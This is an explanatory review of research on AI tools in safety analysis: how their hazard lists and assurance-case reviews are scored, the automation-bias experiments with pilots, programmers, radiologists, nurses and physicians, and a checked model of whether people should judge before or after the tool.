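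An AI tool for safety analysis can itself cause harm, for example if someone emails out a report with unresolved errors, or if nobody can tell which version of the model wrote it. The team used hazards like these and the known weaknesses of such tools to draw up 29 principles, 21 for the analysis and eight for the software around it. They then had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of the principles it recovered. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 working together, it recovered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight software principles. A weaker pair of models recovered 12 and three.

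The gap between stronger and weaker models on the same task is large. The absolute scores mean less, because a program assigned them by searching the output for certain word patterns, and no expert judged whether the passages made sense. A sentence about audit logs could count even if it gave bad advice. Tetteh and colleagues also wrote the answer key themselves, using the same method as the tool. As a check, they removed all the principles from the model's instructions. The tool then raised even more of the hazards peculiar to AI tools, so it wasn't merely repeating its prompt. When it analysed hardware, it scored zero out of eight on the principles for the surrounding software, as it should have. They also disclose that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions. None of these tests measures how many of the real hazards in a pump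 or a brake the tool would find.

### Safety arguments

Review bodies also receive assurance cases, which are structured arguments that lead from evidence, such as test results, to the claim that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The top claim for an infusion pump might be that it is safe on a hospital ward. Narrower claims, such as that the pump can't deliver an overdose, would support the top claim, and tests would support the narrower ones. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

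A reviewer of an assurance case has to find unsupported claims, circular reasoning and evidence that is too weak for the conclusion. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash do this for four published cases, including one for a patient-controlled painkiller pump and one for part of a self-driving system. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, with three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, for a total of 960 reviews. There was no answer key, so one team member rated every review on five-point scales, following guidelines agreed with a colleague.

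The reviews were much more informative when the models had detailed instructions. On a scale where 1 is best, average ratings for informativeness were between 2.65 and 3.65 when the models received only a description of the criterion. They improved to between 1.1 and 2.05 when the prompt also took the models through the task step by step. DeepSeek-R1, for example, pointed out that the pump's assurance case claimed to prevent overinfusion (giving the patient too much of the drug) without offering any evidence. This is a serious gap in a safety case, but it is fairly easy to find because the evidence is missing altogether. Judging whether a laboratory test on three pumps was enough would take much more knowledge of pumps.

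All four models sometimes made things up, for instance by referring to parts of the argument that did not exist. They also failed at some clerical work. Two of the cases contained duplicate labels, a known error. A few lines of ordinary code could have listed all the duplicates, but the models didn't always do so, even when the prompt told them to.

The models also gave each case an overall mark. Yu and colleagues found almost no agreement between models on the marks for individual cases, even though every model's average fell between 2.5 and 3.75 out of 5. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The values ran from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve were negative. Fleiss' kappa is a strict measure for a five-point scale, because it treats a 2 and a 3 as disagreeing just as much as a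 1 and a 5. Even so, a review body that relies on one model's mark for a particular case could easily have got a different mark from another model.

### Why the answers are hard to score

Yu and colleagues had no answer key because companies keep such material confidential. More openness would solve only part of the problem. Siddique argues that safety analysis is inherently hard to score. A test of programming ability can check answers by running the code, but a hazard list can't be checked that way.

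No one knows the full list of hazards in a real system. The invented infusion pump had exactly ten serious faults because it was defined that way, but a real review body knows only the faults that people have found so far, and some hazards are discovered years later, in an accident. This makes misses harder to detect than false alarms. An expert can expose a false alarm by examining the entry, but can recognise a miss only by thinking of the hazard independently or finding it on someone else's list, which may have the same gap.

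Researchers can reduce the problem by adding valid new findings to the answer key. *Beyond Words* (2024), a comparison of models and people on security risk analysis, let senior reviewers add a threat if a person or a model had raised it and the reviewers found it convincing. Suppose experts list ten hazards, and a model lists eight of those and four others. Against the experts' list, the model has found 80 per cent and raised four false alarms. If reviewers then accept three of the four as real, the key grows to 13 hazards. The model now scores 85 per cent (11 of 13) and the experts 77 per cent (10 of 13), although neither list has changed. Both scores are still too high if there are hazards that nobody thought of.

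The choice of experts also affects the result. In *Beyond Words*, the two people who analysed the scenarios had three and five years of experience, while the three reviewers who checked the answers had between 15 and 45. A model that performs as well as the analysts may therefore not match the reviewers.

Even experts of the same standing disagree. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers analysing the same system will draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a large one). They divide the system up differently and include different amounts of detail. A model's list that differs from the reference may therefore be wrong, or it may divide the system up in another sensible way.

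Comparing two lists therefore requires deciding when two entries describe the same hazard, and this decision can affect the result more than any other factor. Tetteh and colleagues first matched the output of different models by label and found total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. They then counted shared words. When they instead compared meanings, using a language model built for that purpose, match rates rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. But a comparison that is too loose may treat a valve that sticks open and a valve that sticks closed as the same hazard.

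A hazard's severity depends on where people will use the system. In Siddique's example, a robot arm that moves unexpectedly is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell, a serious one in a rehabilitation clinic, and a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia who may not react to a warning. An examiner can't grade the answer "serious" as right or wrong without knowing the setting. Including the setting in the question makes grading easier, but it also makes the question easier to answer, because it supplies information that a good reviewer would have had to ask for.

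*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, and it concludes that current models are still far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. Multiple-choice answers are simple to score, but each question includes the right answer among its options, and a reviewer with a 600-page file has no list of possible answers to choose from.

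Researchers can compare a model's assessments with the past decisions of research ethics boards, but the overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose a board approves 90 studies out of 100 and rejects ten. A model that approves everything agrees with the board 90 per cent of the time but catches none of the ten, so reporting only overall agreement would make a useless model look quite good. Because a board's past decisions can be mistaken, even full agreement could not show that the model was better than the board.

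Siddique concludes that the lack of rigorous benchmarks is permanent, which seems too strong. Nobody can score completeness, but researchers can count false alarms. They can also test whether a model, given only documents from before a recall, finds the hazard that led to it. The main difficulty is that the model may have read about the recall during training. Collier and colleagues therefore want test cases that are not public, so that a model has to reason about the product instead of repeating what it has read.

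### What newer models would change

Nearly all these results come from models older than those now in use. Collier and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5. The chemical plant study and the sensor benchmark appeared in 2026 but used models such as GPT-4o. Of the studies that reported a score, only the one on the self-analysing tool used a model as recent as Claude Opus 4.8. The finding that 19 to 37 per cent of scenarios were valid is therefore a poor estimate of how well a current model would do on the same diagram.

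Some of the errors look like ones that better models would make less often. When Collier and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 how tall a 150-centimetre person would be when standing on a three-centimetre strawberry, it answered 153 centimetres, and it made the same mistake with a banana. A model that fails to account for fruit being squashed will also struggle with valves and tanks, so progress here should reduce the number of impossible scenarios. The gap between the stronger and weaker pairs in the STPA study also suggests that better models would help, though only for one unusual task. Other faults have more to do with how people set the tool up. For example, the product experts complained that ChatGPT cited no safety standards, but it could cite some when the researchers asked for them. Rewording the prompts did not fix its deeper weaknesses.

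Likelihood scores, by contrast, depend on failure records, because a model can't work out from a drawing how often one supplier's valve sticks. If the applicant hasn't supplied those records, a more capable model can only make a better guess or, preferably, request them. Siddique claims more broadly that operational experience and judgement come from years of making predictions and seeing how they turn out, and that giving a model more documents to search won't replace this. This is plausible but unproven. Engineers record much of their experience in accident reports, and a model can read more of those than any engineer could. But companies often keep their incident records private because they fear lawsuits, so developers can't train new models on those records.

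Safety assessments from better models may also be harder to evaluate. When ChatGPT proposed eye protection for a hammer, an expert could dismiss the idea at once. If a current model reports an interaction between two control systems that nobody on the panel had considered, the experts may need days of analysis or a test on the real equipment to find out whether the interaction is a hazard or a false alarm.

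## What do reviewers miss after reading a tool's assessment?

A mistake in a tool's assessment does no harm if the reviewer notices it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people notice such mistakes, first with students and pilots in flight simulators and later with programmers, nurses and doctors. People who receive wrong advice usually do worse than people who receive none, and they tend to overlook whatever the tool leaves out. But correct advice can help a great deal, so the same tool may improve some reviews and make others worse.

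### Students and pilots

In 1999 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which eighty students did a simplified flying task. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map never did.

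Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Blind faith in the aid can't be the whole explanation, because on average these students underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent.

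Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Before a simulated flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them still shut down an engine when the alert system gave a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

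### Accountability, training and warnings

People tend to put less effort into a shared task, and some may treat working with a machine as sharing the task. The aided students who felt that the aid took over responsibility made more errors, so making people answerable for the result might help. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

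*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance. A difference appeared only when the researchers afterwards compared pilots who said they had felt accountable with those who had not. Feeling accountable may make pilots check, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A review body that requires a signature is imposing accountability, and this experiment gives little reason to think that the signature alone will make reviewers open the file.

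The pilots were also likely to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. So a reviewer may sincerely but mistakenly write that she confirmed a tool's rating against the test report.

Training worked a little better in a second experiment, with 144 students. Skitka taught some of them about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes and how to prevent them. Those students followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. None of these measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid didn't announce them. This makes sense for the "Verify" label, which could appear only on instructions the aid gave.

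### Programmers who start from a draft

Code review is more like safety review than flying is, because someone other than the author checks a program for faults before it goes into use. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, write 72 reviews of short programs. The researchers had seeded the programs with known faults to measure how many the reviewers found. Some of the faults were bugs, and others made the code slow or hard to maintain.

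In a third of the reviews, the developer started without an existing review. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers wrote a review that listed every seeded fault, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and presented it as automatically generated. This last version imitates a future tool that misses nothing important.

| | No draft | ChatGPT's draft | Draft with every seeded fault |
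|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of seeded faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines of code commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's draft reported about four more problems per review, but did not find more of the seeded faults. The extra problems were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the seeded faults 2.2 on average and ChatGPT's additional findings 1.6. In one of those findings, ChatGPT praised a piece of code as sound and suggested explaining it in a comment. The faults that ChatGPT missed included a function that gave wrong answers because it converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

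ChatGPT's drafts contained 42 per cent of the seeded faults on average. Developers given a draft reached 50 per cent, so if they kept all the faults it contained, they found only about one in seven of those it had missed. Developers without a draft found half of all the faults. If the others had also found half of the faults the draft missed, they would have reached about 71 per cent. This calculation is rough, because it treats medians as averages and assumes that the faults ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find. But it is consistent with where the developers looked, since those with a draft mostly commented on the places it had already marked, while those without one ranged more widely over the code.

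The drafts saved no time, even when complete, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The drafts also did not make developers more confident in their reviews.

The experiment is too small to show that ChatGPT's drafts made no difference to detection. If developers working alone would find half the faults, the regression results are compatible with developers who read a draft finding anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The experiment does show that four extra findings per review can look like progress when the number of serious faults found has not changed. Tufano and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the draft only after they have submitted their own comments, but developers may not like that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish company: one offered its review at the start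 and the other waited for questions. Developers mostly preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

### Radiologists who can see the evidence

The developers might have done better by reading more of the code, but people also follow wrong advice about evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. They saw a suggested rating for each and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

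Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the tool's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better after a wrong suggestion, but they still gave the right rating only 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent after a right one.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, where people follow a tool without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available, from strong automation bias, where they follow it even though they know of such evidence. The radiologists fit neither description well, because they looked at the image, but a suggestion of "probably benign" may have changed what they thought they saw in it. Requiring reviewers to open the original file would address weak automation bias but do little for a reviewer when the tool's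 assessment has already changed how they read the file.

Radiologists also missed more cancers when the AI failed to flag them. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. Both experiments included many more AI errors than a working system would make, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiments show that AI errors can mislead radiologists, but they don't measure how many cancers screening programmes miss as a result.

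### Nurses and good or bad predictions

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe how they tested both sides of the trade-off. They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to read ten past intensive-care cases each and rate how worried they were about each patient, from 1 to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients who later needed emergency care and low ratings to the rest. Depending on the set-up, participants had no help, an AI estimate of the risk of an emergency, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or both.

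Participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were at their best, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were at their most misleading. These percentages measure changes in how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. Suppose that, without AI, they rated their concern at 8 for emergencies and 4 for other patients on average. A 60 per cent improvement would widen the gap from 4 points to 6.4. If they did 100 per cent worse, the gap would disappear, and at 120 per cent worse, they would be slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

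The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy. Its misleading predictions impaired the nurses' judgement on those cases, so the two did not cover for each other as they could have. The researchers say that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and they do not attribute the results to laziness. However, most participants were students, and experienced nurses at a bedside have more information than a chart provides.

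### Faulty advice from language models

Language models add fluent reasons to their answers, which could make their errors either easier or harder to spot. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with physicians and ChatGPT-4o, and Sánchez reports the outcome. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six sets of suggestions. That group's diagnostic reasoning was less accurate than the other group's. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians.

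*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved alone. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability that starts above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold.

Some of this also happens with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, but some believed it came from an AI and others from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. A review body that replaces a colleague's memo with a tool's may therefore not add a new weakness, unless the tool is wrong more often or about different things.

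Some results from working alongside an LLM are good too. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of its responses, though they often called them mild, and AMIE would correct an error when they questioned it. The researchers concluded that cardiologists usually identify such errors, and that the pairing makes fewer errors overall. The 6.5 per cent comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they believed.

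Reviewers can also ignore correct advice. In a trial of 50 physicians in Sánchez's review, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent on complex written cases, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers did not measure why access helped so little, but they suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions.

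### How often must the tool be right?

Whether a tool helps on balance depends on how much people gain from its right answers, how much they lose from its wrong ones, and how often it is right. Suppose that a right answer improves detection by g percentage points and a wrong one worsens it by l points. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, the average change in detection is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

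This is positive only when p is greater than l / (g + l). If g is 10 points and l is 40, both invented values, the tool has to be right in more than 40/50, or 80 per cent, of cases. It adds five points on average if it is right in 90 per cent of cases, and subtracts five if it is right in 70 per cent.

The infusion pump from earlier is exactly at the break-even point. The reviewer now has both the 600-page file and the summary that covers eight of its ten faults. Without the summary, she finds 70 per cent of the faults, or seven on average. With it, she finds 80 per cent of the eight listed faults, or 6.4 on average, but only 30 per cent of the two omitted ones, or 0.6. The total is still seven.

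The same calculation can be done with measured results from Skitka's students. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, aided students responded correctly 94 per cent of the time and unaided students 82 per cent, a gain of nearly 13 points. On the 12 events that the aid got wrong, aided students were right 47 per cent of the time. Unaided students were right more than 98 per cent of the time, if not following the aid's false instructions counts as correct even though they never received them. The loss is just over 51 points, so the break-even point is again about 80 per cent. The aid was right on 88 per cent of events, so the aided group still finished ahead despite its missed alarms, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

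A larger Swedish trial of breast cancer screening likewise shows that readers who are vulnerable to a tool's errors can still find more cancers with it when the tool is good enough. The trial, which Sánchez also reviews, included more than 105,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0, with no increase in false alarms at the interim check and 44 per cent less reading work. The trial tested a whole way of organising screening, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one wrong prompt on one reader.

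Experiments often omit a number used in the formula. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so their 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is the sum of g and l. If right suggestions had raised accuracy by 20 points, l would be 40 and the break-even point 67 per cent. If they had raised it by only five, l would be 55 and the break-even point 92 per cent. For the nurses, the best and worst results imply a break-even point between 59 and 69 per cent, but only if every prediction were as good or as bad as those extremes.

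The formula also counts all cases equally, which a safety reviewer would not. Suppose the tool's errors fall on hazards three times as harmful as the ones it gets right. With the same g and l, the tool then has to be right in 120/130 (92 per cent) of cases. A supplier's figure for overall accuracy is of little use if the tool does well on missing signatures and badly on rare failures that kill people. The values of g and l can also change. Reviewers who have seen a tool get its last 200 cases right may check the next one less carefully, so a more accurate tool might produce fewer errors but a larger loss from each.

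### Do professionals resist better?

Many experiments on automation bias used people who had no reason to care about the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The count of nine is approximate because the survey lists one study twice and then divides the group into ten. Of those ten, five recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave people with relevant training tasks unlike their work. The remaining three studied experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

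All seven studies of people without a real stake found automation bias, but four of the seven studies of experts doing their own kind of work found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. If so, experiments with students and online workers exaggerate the danger for a professional board, whose members have reputations to protect and usually care whether the drug or reactor is safe.

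This weakens the case for alarm, but perhaps by less than the count of studies suggests. A small study can easily miss a moderate effect, and a simple count gives weak and strong studies equal weight. Very experienced radiologists, doing something close to their daily work, still got most ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. Seniority seems to help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced training was strongly protective, though the researchers want larger groups to confirm it.

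It is also unclear what protects experts from bias. If it is motivation, most boards are well placed, but if it is the ability to judge the raw evidence quickly, a board member has that ability for only part of the file. A toxicologist may see at once that a summary misreads an animal study, yet be no better than an educated layperson at judging the statistics chapter or the software tests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to make predictions, which involve more uncertainty than questions about the present, and a safety review is largely a prediction about harm.

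Expertise is a reason to expect a smaller l in the formula, but not an l of zero. If experts lose 15 points from a wrong answer instead of 40, and still gain ten from a right one, the tool needs to be right only 60 per cent of the time. A board should have evidence from its own files before assuming this of its members, since the surveyed experts were mostly clinicians using quite different tools.

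### Explanations and confidence scores

So far, there is little evidence that giving a tool's reasons helps reviewers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the nurse study, accompanying the AI's predictions with notes that highlighted the relevant data did not significantly change the results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians could revise their diagnoses after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing its chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads up to the answer. When the answer was misleading, physicians often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates do not suggest that the reasoning helped, but they are very imprecise, and the measure does not distinguish physicians who stuck to their first answer from those the model misled.

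A good explanation has to make checking easier than redoing the work. A circle around a spot on a mammogram does this, because the radiologist can look at the spot. A page of fluent argument for a diagnosis may not, since judging it can take as much thought as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this difference may explain why AI has helped more with finding tumours and polyps than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this. He also warns that an explanation written after the model has answered can raise trust without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In a safety file, a page number and the measured volume in decibels are more useful than the statement "the pump is safe because its alarms meet accepted standards".

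Confidence scores, by contrast, are meant to show reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial design in which AI-trained physicians use ChatGPT-5.1. They see the model's overall accuracy and, for each case, a colour that signals how confident they can be in its advice. The accuracy figure corrects a general overestimate of the tool, a correction Skitka's students would not have needed because they already thought their aid was worse than it was. The colours can help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones.

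Suppose a tool makes 100 statements about a file, ten of them wrong, and marks 20 in red as doubtful and the rest in green. If eight of the ten errors are red, a reviewer can catch most of the errors by checking only the 20 red statements. If the colours are no better than chance, only about two of the errors will be red. The rest will be green, and she may be less likely to check them than if the tool had used no colours. A review body would need to know how often the green statements are wrong on files like its own before trusting such a display.

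Reasons and colours don't help with a fault that the tool never mentions. For this, the reviewer needs information about the tool itself, such as the kinds of fault it tends to leave out. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend providing it for searches of text or images, where tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. The studies they surveyed disagree on whether general information of this kind reduces over-reliance. A note that "this tool often omits battery tests" at least gives the reviewer something specific to look up in the 600 pages, unlike a warning to be careful.

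## Should people judge before the tool does, or after?

A review body that uses an AI tool must decide whether the tool or the reviewer assesses a case first. In tool-first review, the tool assesses the case and the reviewer checks its assessment. In person-first review, the reviewer assesses the case and the tool then checks for anything she missed. In separate review, the reviewer and the tool assess the case independently, and someone then compares the results. A body can also restrict the tool to clerical work, such as formatting worksheets, and leave all safety judgements to people.

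A reviewer should probably judge first, or at least separately, if the tool is worse than she is at finding faults. If the tool is better, the order seems to matter much less, and tool-first review may have a slight advantage. A review body often can't tell whether the tool or the reviewer is better, because the faults a tool misses are hard to count.

### How a tool's list narrows a search

Siddique's paper *The Competence Shadow* offers a mathematical model of the choice. It starts from four ways in which reading a tool's hazard list could make an engineer worse at finding the hazards that are not on it:

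- The list frames the search. If the tool has sorted an infusion pump's hazards by component, the engineer may not think of a nurse who silences the wrong pump. The model assumes that 80 per cent of the possible hazards stay within her reach.
- Checking the list uses up her attention. Checking has a clear end, while a search for missing hazards could go on indefinitely. The model assumes that 30 per cent of her effort is left for searching.
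- She doubts any hazard that the tool did not list, because the tool has processed far more analyses than she has. The model assumes that she keeps 70 per cent of such findings.
- Managers who see a first analysis appear within minutes shorten the schedule, for instance from 40 hours to 24. That leaves her 60 per cent of the time.

Siddique multiplies these, and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 is about 0.10. So the engineer keeps only a tenth of her usual ability to find hazards that the tool missed. Call this remaining share r. If she finds a share h of all hazards when working alone, and the tool finds a share t, tool-first review finds

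t + (1 − t) × r × h

In the worked example, the engineer alone finds 85 per cent of hazards and the tool finds 65 per cent. Out of 100 hazards, the tool lists 65 and the engineer keeps them all. She then finds only three of the other 35, or about 8.6 per cent. The total is 68, which is 17 fewer than she would have found without the tool.

For separate review, the example has three people and one tool. On 30 of every 100 hazards, all the checkers succeed or fail together, and they fail on 12. On the other 70 their errors are independent, so a hazard escapes only if everyone overlooks it. With n people, separate review finds

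1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − h)ⁿ × (1 − t)

This comes to 88 per cent.

In person-first review, the engineer finds 85 hazards before the tool starts, which leaves 15. The tool would normally find 65 per cent of those, but Siddique assumes that giving it the engineer's list narrows its search, so it misses 30 per cent of the hazards it would otherwise have found. The engineer then accepts 70 per cent of the real hazards it suggests. That adds 15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7, or nearly five, for a total of about 90.

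In the fourth arrangement, the tool does only clerical work and the engineer does all the thinking. It scores 84 per cent, just below the engineer's usual 85, because some tasks look clerical but are not. For example, a tool that tidies a worksheet might merge "alarm too quiet" with "alarm fails to sound", which would remove one hazard. The score does not account for the time the tool saves. An engineer who spent that time looking for more hazards might well beat 85 per cent.

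| Arrangement | People in the example | Cut in their time | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without a tool | 1 | None | 85% |
| Tool-first | 1 | 40% | 68% |
| Separate | 3 | None | 88% |
| Person-first | 1 | None | 90% |
| Clerical work only | 1 | None | 84% |

Siddique calls the values illustrative and "not empirically measured" in safety engineering. The qualitative conclusions are supposed to hold for a wide range of values. But as the table shows, the arrangements in the example also differ in number of people and amount of time.

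### Checking the model

One of the printed results is wrong. Siddique says that tool-first review matches the engineer working alone once the tool finds 74 per cent of hazards. The condition in the paper is

t ≥ h × (1 − r) / (1 − r × h)

With the paper's values this gives 84 per cent. If the tool finds 74 hazards out of 100, the engineer adds about two of the remaining 26, for a total of about 76, well short of the 85 she would find alone. Because she adds so little to the tool's list, the tool has to be almost as good as she is. The corrected model therefore gives more reason to be cautious about tool-first review.

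The high score for separate review depends mostly on having three people. With one person and the tool, the formula gives 84 per cent. With three people and no tool, it gives 87.8 per cent, and adding the tool raises that only to 87.9. Tool-first review also improves with three people, to about 73 per cent. Siddique attributes the whole 20-point gap between the two arrangements to their structure, but the gap shrinks to about 15 points when both have three people.

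The 84 per cent for one person and a tool can't be right either if the person alone finds 85 per cent, since a combined list can't contain fewer real hazards than her own. The formula makes a deduction for shared blind spots in separate review, but the 85 per cent baseline has no such deduction. For one person without a tool, the same formula gives 77.5 per cent. So by this formula, the tool adds nearly seven points to a lone reviewer's score but almost nothing to a panel of three.

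Person-first review ranks first partly because the calculation deducts nothing for its blind spots. Suppose separate review with one person followed the same rules, except that the tool isn't shown the person's list and so loses nothing from its search. Separate review would then find 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.65, or 92 per cent, which is more than person-first review finds.

Time makes an even larger difference. Siddique expects managers to shorten separate review too, leaving reviewers 85 per cent of their time, but does not apply this cut in the example. If it is applied to the engineer in person-first review, the score falls from 90 to about 81 per cent. If she loses 40 per cent of her time, as in the tool-first example, the score falls to 67 per cent, slightly below tool-first review. These losses are probably exaggerated, because in the model losing 40 per cent of the time means losing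 40 per cent of the findings. Engineers are likely to find the obvious hazards early, so the last hours of a review should yield fewer findings than the first.

The model also has no way to include false alarms, because it treats everything on the tool's list as real. In the chemical plant study, between 63 and 81 per cent of the scenarios that language models wrote were invalid. If three out of four of the tool's new suggestions in person-first review are false, the engineer has to examine about 27 suggestions to gain her five extra hazards. In tool-first review, much of the attention she spends on checking goes to removing false entries. This extra work could change which arrangement is best.

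Experiments on automation bias give rough values to replace the invented r. On faults that the tool had missed, people kept about 29 per cent of their normal detection rate in the code review experiment, 55 per cent in the breast-screening study and 61 per cent in Skitka's flying task. With these values and the same detection rates of 85 and 65 per cent, tool-first review finds 74 to 83 per cent of hazards. To match the engineer alone, the tool would need to find 69 to 80 per cent. These tasks were not hazard analysis, and the code review figure is an estimate, but the results suggest that tool-first review does less damage than the model implies.

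One conclusion still holds after these checks. If a tool finds fewer faults than the reviewer, and she adds little to its list after reading it, the review will be only slightly better than the tool alone and may be worse than the reviewer alone. This is true for one reviewer or three, as long as each adds little. The model does not show that person-first review beats separate review, because the two-point difference between them depends on unequal assumptions.

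### Making people answer first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These obstacles are called cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think for themselves.

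When the AI was wrong, participants identified the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27 per cent with an obstacle, and 49 per cent with no AI. The obstacles therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

Across all the questions, though, participants did about equally well with obstacles (57 per cent) and without them (56 per cent), and both groups beat people with no AI (42 per cent). If the obstacles helped when the AI was wrong but made no difference overall, they must have made people somewhat less likely to benefit when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three obstacles, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes.

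The pattern was similar among professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight had to give a provisional answer before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who answered first.

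The researchers looked separately at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the answer key is most reliable. When the AI was wrong about these, the radiologists who answered first were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94 per cent, compared with 96. On these estimates, answering first adds four points when the AI is wrong and loses two when it is right, so it raises average accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings. This AI was wrong on about 6 per cent of all findings. But the estimates are imprecise because the groups were small, and they count a missed tumour and a trivial mistake equally.

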